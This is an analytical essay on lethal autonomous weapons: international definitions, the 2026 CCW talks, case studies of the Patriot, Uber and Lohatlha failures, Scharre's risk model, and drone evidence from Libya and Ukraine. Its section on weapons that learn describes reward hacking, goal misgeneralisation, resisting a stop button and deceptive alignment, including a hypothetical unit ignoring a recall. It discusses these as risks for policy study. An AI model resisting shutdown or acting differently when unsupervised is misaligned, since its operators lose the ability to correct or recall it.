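According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), several states thought the exclusion was a loophole. Ireland, which shared a concern raised by Brazil and Pakistan, argued that an operator's assessment of a target gets less reliable the longer and further a weapon flies. For example, if an officer identifies ten ammunition trucks at noon and the weapon reaches them at four, the soldiers may have abandoned the trucks by then and refugees may be driving them. Bangladesh preferred the wording "a group of specific targets",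 so that a person would have to pick out every vehicle. The chair kept his own word order and relied on the recorded explanation.

### A loitering munition under each definition

Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition over an area ten kilometres square and sets it to search for armoured vehicles for two hours. A neural network compares camera images with the images it was trained on, and the munition dives on the first object that matches with at least 90% confidence. Nobody approves the strike, but the operator can call the munition back by radio. The Israeli SPICE-250, a guided bomb, has a similar mode that learns the features of a type of target before a strike and then matches them against images from its seeker.

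| Definition | Does the munition count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 to 2022 | No | It matches images and understands no one's intent |
| Britain, since 2022 | Unclear | Choosing the class, area and time may or may not be enough human involvement |
| China's "unacceptable" weapon | No | The operator can stop it, it looks for one class of target, and it does not evolve |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes | It selects and engages a target after activation |
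| ICRC | Yes | It does so without human intervention |
| CCW draft, December 2025 | Yes | Setting the target's parameters does not exclude it |
| CCW experts' report, September 2026 | Yes | The operator named a class and the munition chose the vehicle |

The munition fits awkwardly even into Britain's old "automated" category, because a neural network does not follow rules that anybody could write down.

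Small changes to the example would change some of the answers. If officers had found a particular tank company and sent the munition after it, the munition would fall outside the September 2026 definition, even with the same software and warhead. If the operator had no radio link, China would still not class the weapon as unacceptable, because the weapon would look for one class of target and would not evolve.

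Classifying the munition as autonomous does not make it illegal. The ICRC would allow it to target tanks, within limits, because a tank is a military objective by nature and is very unlikely to become a civilian object before the strike. The ICRC would not allow it to target buses, even ones the army was using, because a bus may return to civilian use within hours.

### Precision and permissiveness

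Governments have some good reasons to want a strict definition. Soldiers, manufacturers and judges need to be able to tell whether a ban covers a given weapon. China argues that because the technology has both civilian and military uses, broader talks create more disagreement among states and make any agreement less likely. It wants the experts to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that attack equipment from those that attack people.

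Defensive systems are the best case for a narrower definition. A ship's gun may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, too little time for the crew to approve each shot. A functional definition puts the gun in the same category as a drone that hunts people. China warns that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence, and a navy would have good reason to object if a badly written ban took away its missile defences.

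But a broad definition does not require a broad ban. The CCW text prohibits weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulates the others, and a treaty could regulate missile defences lightly while banning drones that hunt people. Sari sees a risk of a total ban only if states insist that people make every legal judgement before launch. No autonomous weapon could meet that rule, because it identifies its particular target after launch. Neither the ICRC nor the states drafting the text accept that all autonomous weapons should be banned.

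Critics of strict definitions say they permit nearly everything an army might want. Russell said that Britain, under its definition, was "not denying itself anything except for weapons that may never exist". The criticism is fair to both the old British definition and the Chinese one, since both would allow the cheap drones at the centre of his argument about scale, which need only find people and attack them. Nor can the definitions be defended as more precise, because "understanding intent" and "exceeding human expectations" are harder to test than whether a person approved a strike.

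The word "fully" can have the same effect as a strict definition. During the November 2026 talks, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cited a report that experts said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. That week, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists said armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been deployed in a few places. Both claims could be right if "fully autonomous" excludes weapons whose operators chose the area and the class of target. The disagreement is also partly about facts, because public information does not always show what part a person played in an attack, as Anews notes.

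A government can also accept a broad definition and still oppose a treaty, as the United States does. Russia argued in September that existing law already covers weapons that use AI and that there was no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It added that autonomous weapons could greatly help in complying with the laws of war. Neither country's position depends on the claim that such weapons require AGI, so their opposition does not support that claim.

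### The experts' report of September 2026

The experts finished after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report is officially dated September 4, but the delegates agreed on it by consensus early the next morning. It is not binding. Besides the definition, it affirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, requires human control and judgement to ensure that their use is lawful, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

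Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening the text. In the final days, the text lost its references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. A month earlier, the ICRC had called the requirement of predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. Losing that requirement matters most for weapons with narrow software, because an operator who cannot predict what a classifier will mistake for a tank has little control over what the weapon attacks.

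The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have, according to a United Nations transcript of September 3. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The coalition's complaint extended to the definition, but at its core, it still defined the weapons by what they do, and no state managed to add a test of intelligence or learning.

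Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. It said that references to human control should not be read as requiring a person to control a weapon directly at every phase of its use, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. By then 76 states supported negotiating one, according to Human Rights Watch. They included 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority, but not enough because the CCW works by consensus.

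### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand. The United States proposed non-binding guidelines, which would have taken five years to draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating rules at once.

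The conference ended early on November 21 with a compromise. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, so any accord is due by 2028. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate therefore uses the word "elaborate" instead.

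Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, although the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, according to Anews, pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. That committee can pass a resolution by majority vote, but its support could not overcome the objections in Geneva.

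The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The definition may also change in that time. The experts called it a working characterisation and agreed that it would not bind any future understanding, so a state that wants a stricter test can propose one again before 2028.

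## Machines without general intelligence that went out of control

China's proposed ban would cover a weapon that nobody can stop only if it could also learn. But machines with fixed software have already killed people their operators never meant to harm. Three well-known cases, from 2003, 2007 and 2018, help test whether runaway behaviour (level 3) requires any intelligence.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

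The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and launches missiles at hostile ones. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the rules for automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard's designers meant it to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, but the Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

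During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on March 22, 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's computer classified missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of missile from around the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

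The battery also used identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends out a coded signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. A second, unencrypted code might have identified the aircraft, but nobody had loaded it into the battery.

The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. They fired, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired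 in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

This was wrongful killing by a weapon its owners launched (level 2). The Patriot was not out of control, because the crew could have refused to fire, but the computer's mistake led them to misidentify their target.

After that shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had crews put the launchers on standby, Hawley writes, but left the system in automatic mode. On April 2, electromagnetic interference with a Patriot's radar produced a false report of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode, readying the launchers allowed the system to fire, and the first available launcher fired.

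The interceptor carried its own seeker. Hawley thinks it searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and steered into it, killing the pilot. Scharre (2016) is less certain, writing in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that Army investigators still did not know why the interceptor hit that aircraft. On either account, the precaution commanders took after the first shootdown helped cause the second.

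Nobody had to approve the second launch, so after it the death could only have been prevented by aborting the missile in flight. An Army board thought the officer had enough information to do this and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called the board's judgement hindsight, because the crews probably did not know they had fired at an F/A-18. If he is right, the system briefly reached level 3 as well as level 2, because it did something its operators did not want and they did not realise in time that they had to stop it.

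The Patriot also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The two shootdowns of coalition aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriots shot down roughly one in 20,000. The board thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

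### The South African gun of 2007

In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha and killed nine soldiers. Early press reports suggested a computer fault and later ones a mechanical failure, so it is unclear whether the gun's sensors or software played any part. A gun of this kind fires many shells a second, which left the soldiers near it almost no time to take cover or switch it off.

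The gun briefly reached level 3, possibly without making any decision. This is good evidence that runaway behaviour does not require intelligence, but poor evidence about AI, because a broken part could have the same effect on a gun with no computer.

### The Uber test car of 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the source of the timeline below. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

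| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her as an unknown object, which the software assumed would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
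| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and held off emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

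Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. The operator had a clear view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds but spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause.

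Uber's converted Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving the car. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the other three. In Uber's own simulation, software from six months later recognised her 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Both companies had an interest in the results, and Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors, but the findings still suggest that ordinary engineering could have saved her without anything like AGI.

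The crash was an isolated accident (level 1). For most of the approach, the operator could have stopped the car, so it was not a clear case of runaway behaviour. But by the time she looked up, she had only about a second left, too little to regain control.

### Scharre's account of operational risk

Scharre offers a way to compare such cases. He holds that people control an autonomous system by predicting what it will do and correcting it when it does something else. He measures the danger by "damage potential", the harm a failing system could do before somebody corrects it. For a weapon, this depends on its targets, explosive power, rate of attack, ammunition supply and range, and on how long the correction takes.

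He illustrates this with four weapons that find and attack radars, and supposes that all four use the same sensor and software. The first is a homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area around its target. The second is the Harpy, which searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours but can destroy only one target. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles each. One needs a person's approval before each strike, while the other attacks on its own and might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

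If the software began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the homing missile would probably have few friendly radars in view, while a Harpy would have more time to find one. A person could stop the first drone after one bad strike, but the second drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. The four weapons are equally intelligent, so intelligence cannot explain why some are so much more dangerous than others.

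Scharre gives no formula, but a simple product captures the main idea:

*wrong attacks = attacks per minute × share that are wrong × minutes until a person stops them × number of identical units*

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

| Situation | Attacks per minute | Share wrong | Minutes until stopped | Units | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
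| One unit, closely watched | 2 | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| One unit, out of contact | 2 | 5% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A fleet, out of contact | 2 | 5% | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| The same fleet with a shared fault | 2 | 50% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The expected number of wrong attacks rises 20,000-fold from the first row to the last, although the units are no more capable. The product does not account for limited ammunition. If each unit carried eight missiles, it would run out after four minutes, and the fleet in the last row would make 400 wrong attacks instead of 1,000.

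Scharre's account fits the incompetence argument. He notes that an AGI could in theory consider the wider context and adapt to new situations, which would lower the share of mistaken attacks. However, he thinks it would bring more serious dangers.

### Why identical units fail together

A flaw in one machine's software is normally present in all identical machines, so 10,000 drones could all mistake a toy gun for a rifle on the same day. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Nobody had found the problem in testing, although the date line was well known.

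Suppose that 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, one weapon fails per day on average, and there is practically no chance that all 100 fail together. If the failures have a single shared cause, no weapons fail on 99 days out of 100, and all of them fail on the other day. The average is one failure a day in both cases, so a commander who looked only at the average would miss the risk of every weapon failing at once. A long run of safe days is also less reassuring when the cause is shared, because that cause may not have occurred yet.

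A shared flaw does harm only when the machines meet the conditions that trigger it. Uber's other Volvo test cars used the same software as the one that crashed, and by the time of the crash the fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. The operators told investigators that they often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Most of these encounters evidently ended without a collision, perhaps because an operator took over or the car had more room. The last factor in the product should therefore count only the units that meet the same trigger before somebody stops those units.

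Testing cannot find everything that could trigger a loss of control. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter's software, which has more than 20 million lines, would contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody could be sure which.

Rare errors add up over many encounters as well as over many drones. A weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking each friendly aircraft it encountered would attack about 100 times in a million encounters. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in Iraq.

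Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious failures, which Perrow called "normal accidents", are inevitable over a long enough time in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Scharre therefore wants a person to approve each attack separately, so that someone can stop after the first mistake. He thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft in 2003, since the conditions behind the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred.

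Hawley is more doubtful about relying on people. His experience with the Patriot convinced him that an automated system with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever its official mode. An Army general described the job of watching it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Uber operator also had to stay alert during monotonous work, having already driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

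The evidence supports both of them. Human supervision failed to prevent either Patriot shootdown, but it limited the number. After the second, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more during the war. People are often too slow to prevent the first mistake, but they can prevent further ones if the machine pauses between attacks so that they can intervene.

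### Flash wars

Machines with no faults can also go out of control when they interact. In the Berlin Policy Journal interview *We're Building Technologies That Are, by Their Very Nature, Dual Use*, Toby Walsh warned that even well-designed weapons might interact with an enemy's systems in a "nasty feedback loop". A war that starts this way is called a "flash war", after the "flash crash" on the American stock market.

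On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission report summarised by Scharre, the crash began when an automated program made a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of the usual several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell much faster than people can, reacted to the sale, and prices fell rapidly. Each program followed its own instructions, which did not require any understanding of market crashes.

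An armed version might begin on a disputed border. One side's drone comes too close, and the other side's air defences fire at it. The first side's weapons treat the shot as an attack and fire back, which brings in more weapons on both sides. Whether the fighting spreads depends on how many new attacks each attack provokes. If each provokes half an attack on average, a single shot leads to about two attacks in total and the clash dies out. If each provokes two, and a round of replies takes 30 seconds, the tenth round comes after five minutes and contains 1,024 attacks. These numbers are illustrative too. If a person had to spend ten minutes approving each reply, the first round would not have happened by then.

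In 1983 a person's judgement stopped such a chain before it could start. A Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real first strike would involve more than five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, but an automatic system would have responded as programmed.

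The comparison with the stock market is weak. Trading programs can place another order almost instantly and at little cost, whereas weapons must travel to their targets and soon run out of ammunition. A market also connects all its traders through shared prices, but a weapon on one front may never detect a clash on another. Armies can separate their forces and limit where weapons may fire, which would slow the spread of fighting.

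The cause of the flash crash is disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, and a regulator said this conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Scharre thinks the automated programs at least made the crash worse. The crash is therefore good evidence that fast automatic systems can amplify a shock, but weaker evidence that they can create one.

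In other respects, war is more dangerous than a market. Exchanges can halt trading automatically, as they did more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, but armies have no equivalent safeguard. Each army also has a reason to hide how its systems will react, because an enemy who could predict their behaviour could exploit it.

The flash crash killed nobody, so it does not belong at any of the four levels of harm. But the programs acted faster than people could correct them, which is the main feature of runaway behaviour. No known war has started this way. Fear of such accidents may make such a war less likely, since the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* points out that armies have an incentive to keep people in the chain of decisions to avoid rapid attacks on their own side.

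### Whether these are ordinary malfunctions

A defender of the necessity claim might reply that these were ordinary malfunctions. A lorry whose brakes fail on a hill is also out of control, but people don't call it a dangerous robot. The defender might add that the machines had no goal of continuing. The South African gun stopped firing, the Patriots made one mistaken attack at a time, and any battery or magazine eventually runs out.

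Much of this is true. Runaway behaviour itself is not new, and none of these cases comes close to level 4. Someone who fears a machine uprising can learn very little from the misclassification of a Tornado aircraft.

Unlike a runaway lorry, a faulty autonomous weapon looks for things to hit. The lorry endangers whatever is in its path, and people can often get out of the way. Because its software is designed to find and attack targets, a drone that mistakes ambulances for army trucks will turn towards an ambulance, destroy it and search for the next one.

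Limits on power and ammunition are reassuring only if the machine can do little harm before it reaches them. Scharre's hypothetical drone could roam for up to a day, and in that time a fleet of them with the same fault might provoke a war that would continue after the malfunction ended.

### Failures in weapons that learn

The Patriot of 2003 followed rules that people had written. Wood and colleagues adopt a definition under which AI can learn from data and improve its own behaviour, so the Patriot would probably not count as AI. That makes it stronger evidence that harm at level 2, and perhaps a brief loss of control, does not require AGI. But Wood and colleagues also argue that a criticism of one military system may not apply to another, and the Patriot provides little evidence about failures that come from learning.

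*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) lists several such failures. It illustrates most of them with imaginary scenarios and reports no tests, so it shows what might go wrong but not how often. The failures also require very different levels of ability.

The simplest cause is data drift, in which the world changes after training and the software becomes less accurate. For example, soldiers might adopt new uniforms, and a classifier trained on the old ones would make more mistakes. This can happen to a weapon that has no goals. In the Patriot and Uber cases, the machines similarly met conditions their designers had not prepared them for, although the world had not changed since training in either case.

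Reward hacking requires a system that learns to raise a score. In one scenario, commanders tell a weapon to reduce the enemy's presence and measure its success by how little gunfire its sensors detect. The weapon begins to attack anything loud, including building sites and fireworks. In a related failure, goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but causes the wrong behaviour elsewhere. A drone meant to track enemy movements might follow aid convoys instead. A narrow system could have both failures, because neither requires a machine that can do most things people can.

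The last two failures would make a weapon harder to control for longer. In the "stop button problem", a system resists being switched off because that would prevent it from completing its task. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves well under supervision and differently once deployed. Both require more than a classifier, because the system has to represent its operators' commands or tests and change its behavior in response. This is close to Carlsmith's strategic awareness, though perhaps only a small part of it.

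Colijn and Podar imagine a unit ordered to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall because obeying would conflict with that order. A much simpler weapon with a broken radio would also fail to respond to a recall, but its operators could repair the radio or send the order another way. Neither method would be reliable if the weapon had learned to disregard the recall itself.

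## What autonomous targeting has done in recent wars

Most of the public evidence about AI-guided weapons in combat comes from Libya and Ukraine. Manufacturers have a reason to exaggerate what their drones can do alone, and governments accused of using killer robots have a reason to deny it. To test whether dangerous autonomous robots require general intelligence, we need to know whether software without it has chosen targets in real attacks, and whether people died as a result.

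### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In April 2019, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed Government of National Accord. Turkey sent drones, artillery and military advisers to the government, which had pushed Haftar's forces away from the city by early June 2020.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated violations of the arms embargo, reported that drones in this campaign had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave STM's Kargu-2 as an example of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved, and said these systems were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

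Journalists reported this in 2021 as perhaps the first time that robots had hunted people on their own. The panel's wording supports a much weaker claim. The panel attributed the attacks to remotely piloted combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, so it is unclear which attacks involved a Kargu-2. It did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or when and where one had struck. The Verge took the phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops, but in the panel's report it refers to his Pantsir air defence systems. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the Verge article for law students.

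The panel also did not establish that the autonomous mode was on. A drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have one, and the operator may still choose the target. According to the French military site Theatrum Belli, the panel collected most of its evidence from a distance because of the war and the pandemic. The site doubted that anyone who had not intercepted the drones' radio signals could know they were flying autonomously. The nearest footnote cites a confidential source, but it follows a sentence about jamming and may not concern the Kargu-2.

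Kallenborn thought the passage "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find their targets. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, agreed that the Kargu-2 could work this way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute any casualties to one weapon.

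STM's own publicity had encouraged the more dramatic reading. The company advertised face recognition and said that onboard machine learning let the drone respond to targets such as vehicles and people. According to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), STM also said that up to 20 of the drones could operate as a swarm.

After the UN report, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that the Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator presses a button, and that the operator can cancel the attack until the last moment. He said in an interview relayed by The EurAsian Times (2021) that the software only navigates and distinguishes between people, animals and vehicles. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order, which rules out autonomous attacks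 (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*).

These denials do not settle the matter. Demir vouched for Turkish procedures, but the panel was describing an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers. Turkish military sources confirmed to Al-Monitor that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but said the drones had only steered themselves to the target area, where operators on the ground decided what to strike. Their account is plausible, but the sources were anonymous, and the panel had accused their government of breaking the embargo.

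*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an essay from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), judged it "impossible to say" whether the attack had crossed into autonomous warfare. Its guess was that the drones could pick out moving objects in video and perhaps distinguish people from cars, but could not set priorities or plan complex tactics. If that is right, the Kargu-2 had narrow AI whether or not anyone switched on its autonomous mode.

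The panel's list of weapons delivered to the government's side also includes a Harpy, which the panel identified seven weeks before the Kargu-2. The Harpy is designed to choose on its own which radar to attack. If an autonomous weapon did kill someone in Libya, it could have been the Harpy, a much older and simpler weapon that received almost no attention.

In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu argued that people should focus on whether the drone could comply with the laws of war, not on whether a robot had killed someone for the first time. Haftar's troops were retreating, so some of them may have been wounded or trying to surrender, and an image classifier may not recognise an unconscious soldier as someone who must not be attacked. Nasu suggested that software could detect a soldier dropping a weapon, but a badly injured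 soldier may be unable to let go of it.

### Terminal guidance and machine selection

The war in Ukraine provides much more evidence, but most of the "AI drones" there do not choose their own targets. They use terminal guidance. A pilot finds a target, such as a truck, on the drone's video and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the target and steers towards it, even if the radio link fails. Soldiers call this "last-mile autonomy", and both armies now use it routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

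With machine selection, operators send the drone to an area without marking a specific target, such as a truck. Its software then attacks something that resembles a category it has learned from images.

Terminal guidance and machine target selection need similar software, since both have to recognise objects in a moving picture. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance units for Ukrainian drones, told NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that simple image-recognition tools can let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one. A country that has mass-produced terminal guidance has therefore done much of the work needed for machine target selection.

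In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks, and said it hit 41 aircraft. Ukraine also said that when some drones lost their signal, AI kept them on their planned routes and their warheads went off automatically when the drones detected their targets (Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*). People had chosen the bases and the type of target, but the software may have chosen which aircraft some of the drones struck.

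A drone with terminal guidance could also select its own target by accident. Some systems search for a target again after losing sight of it. If a marked truck drives behind a building and a similar one comes out, the drone may follow the second truck, which nobody chose.

### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

Russia and Ukraine both jam satellite navigation and the radio links that carry video and commands. A pilot who loses the link a few seconds before impact will probably miss. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from the front for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said this happens often. Even without jamming, Ukraine's Hornet, a medium-range strike drone, can lose its satellite link when it dives steeply.

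Terminal guidance solves this problem only if the pilot has already marked a target. If the enemy jams a wider area, the pilot may lose the video feed before finding a target to mark. The attacker then has to use a link that resists jamming, attack only fixed targets at known coordinates, or let the software search for targets. Because each army jams the other, both have an incentive to let software search, and better jamming strengthens that incentive.

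A drone that searches for targets on its own can also fly without transmitting, so defenders have no signal to detect or block. Using such drones requires fewer skilled pilots, which matters to Ukraine because its army is smaller than Russia's.

The risk of malfunction is another reason to keep a person involved. One expert warned in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term and thought it too early to talk about fully autonomous weapons. But he also described an operator guiding a drone to the right area, where it searches for and identifies the target itself. The Red Cross would call that an autonomous weapon, even though a person chooses where it goes.

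### How common and how accurate AI guidance is

The most detailed estimates come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) summarises the CSIS findings. The table combines them with two more recent Ukrainian statements.

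| Measure | Figure | Date and origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of small attack drones without terminal guidance | 10–20% | CSIS interviews, published by spring 2026 |
| Hit rate with terminal guidance | 70–80% | The same interviews |
| AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine's armed forces bought | 10,000, in a year when Ukraine made about 2 million drones | 2024, CSIS |
| Successful strikes with AI guidance | Ten times as many as at the start of the year | September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry |
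| Share of battlefield strikes made by drones of any kind | 95% | September 2026, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov |

At a hit rate of 10 to 20%, an army needs an average of five to ten drones per hit. At 70 to 80%, it needs fewer than one and a half. This fits CSIS's finding that one or two drones can now often achieve what used to take eight or nine. But the rates come from interviews, not controlled trials, and manufacturers benefit from high figures. The best units may also have received the guidance systems first, in which case some of the improvement is due to better crews.

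The 10,000 AI-enhanced drones of 2024 were equal to 0.5% of that year's production. Their share has probably grown a lot since, but the ministry's statement, as reported by Hindustan Times, gives only a tenfold rise in strikes, which could mean from 100 to 1,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000. Fedorov's 95% figure, cited in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), includes ordinary piloted drones, so it does not measure autonomy.

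None of these figures counts targets that software chose. The ministry says a person always decides whether to use AI guidance. In tests that September, however, each drone had to detect a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone that passes this test has most of the abilities it would need to find and attack targets on its own.

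CSIS found no weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield that independently located, selected and attacked targets. It also found that uncrewed robots are not necessarily autonomous. In 2026 Ukraine captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said was a first. In a similar operation in December 2024, people controlled the ground robots remotely.

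### Signs of machine selection in 2026

CSIS collected its evidence before the summer of 2026, and its conclusion now looks out of date. In May, Nick Brown of the defence analysts Janes said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards "a rough target area over 100 miles away" and let AI direct them onto whatever Russian military targets they found. The drones' developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*.

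Zhluktenko described the Hornet differently, as having a satellite link to an operator and using target lock, which keeps the drone on course if the link breaks. Both descriptions could be true if the Hornet has more than one mode, or if Brown was describing what it can do and Zhluktenko how crews normally use it. Software may already have chosen hundreds of Russian supply vehicles as targets if Brown's description fits most Hornet attacks, but very few if Zhluktenko's does.

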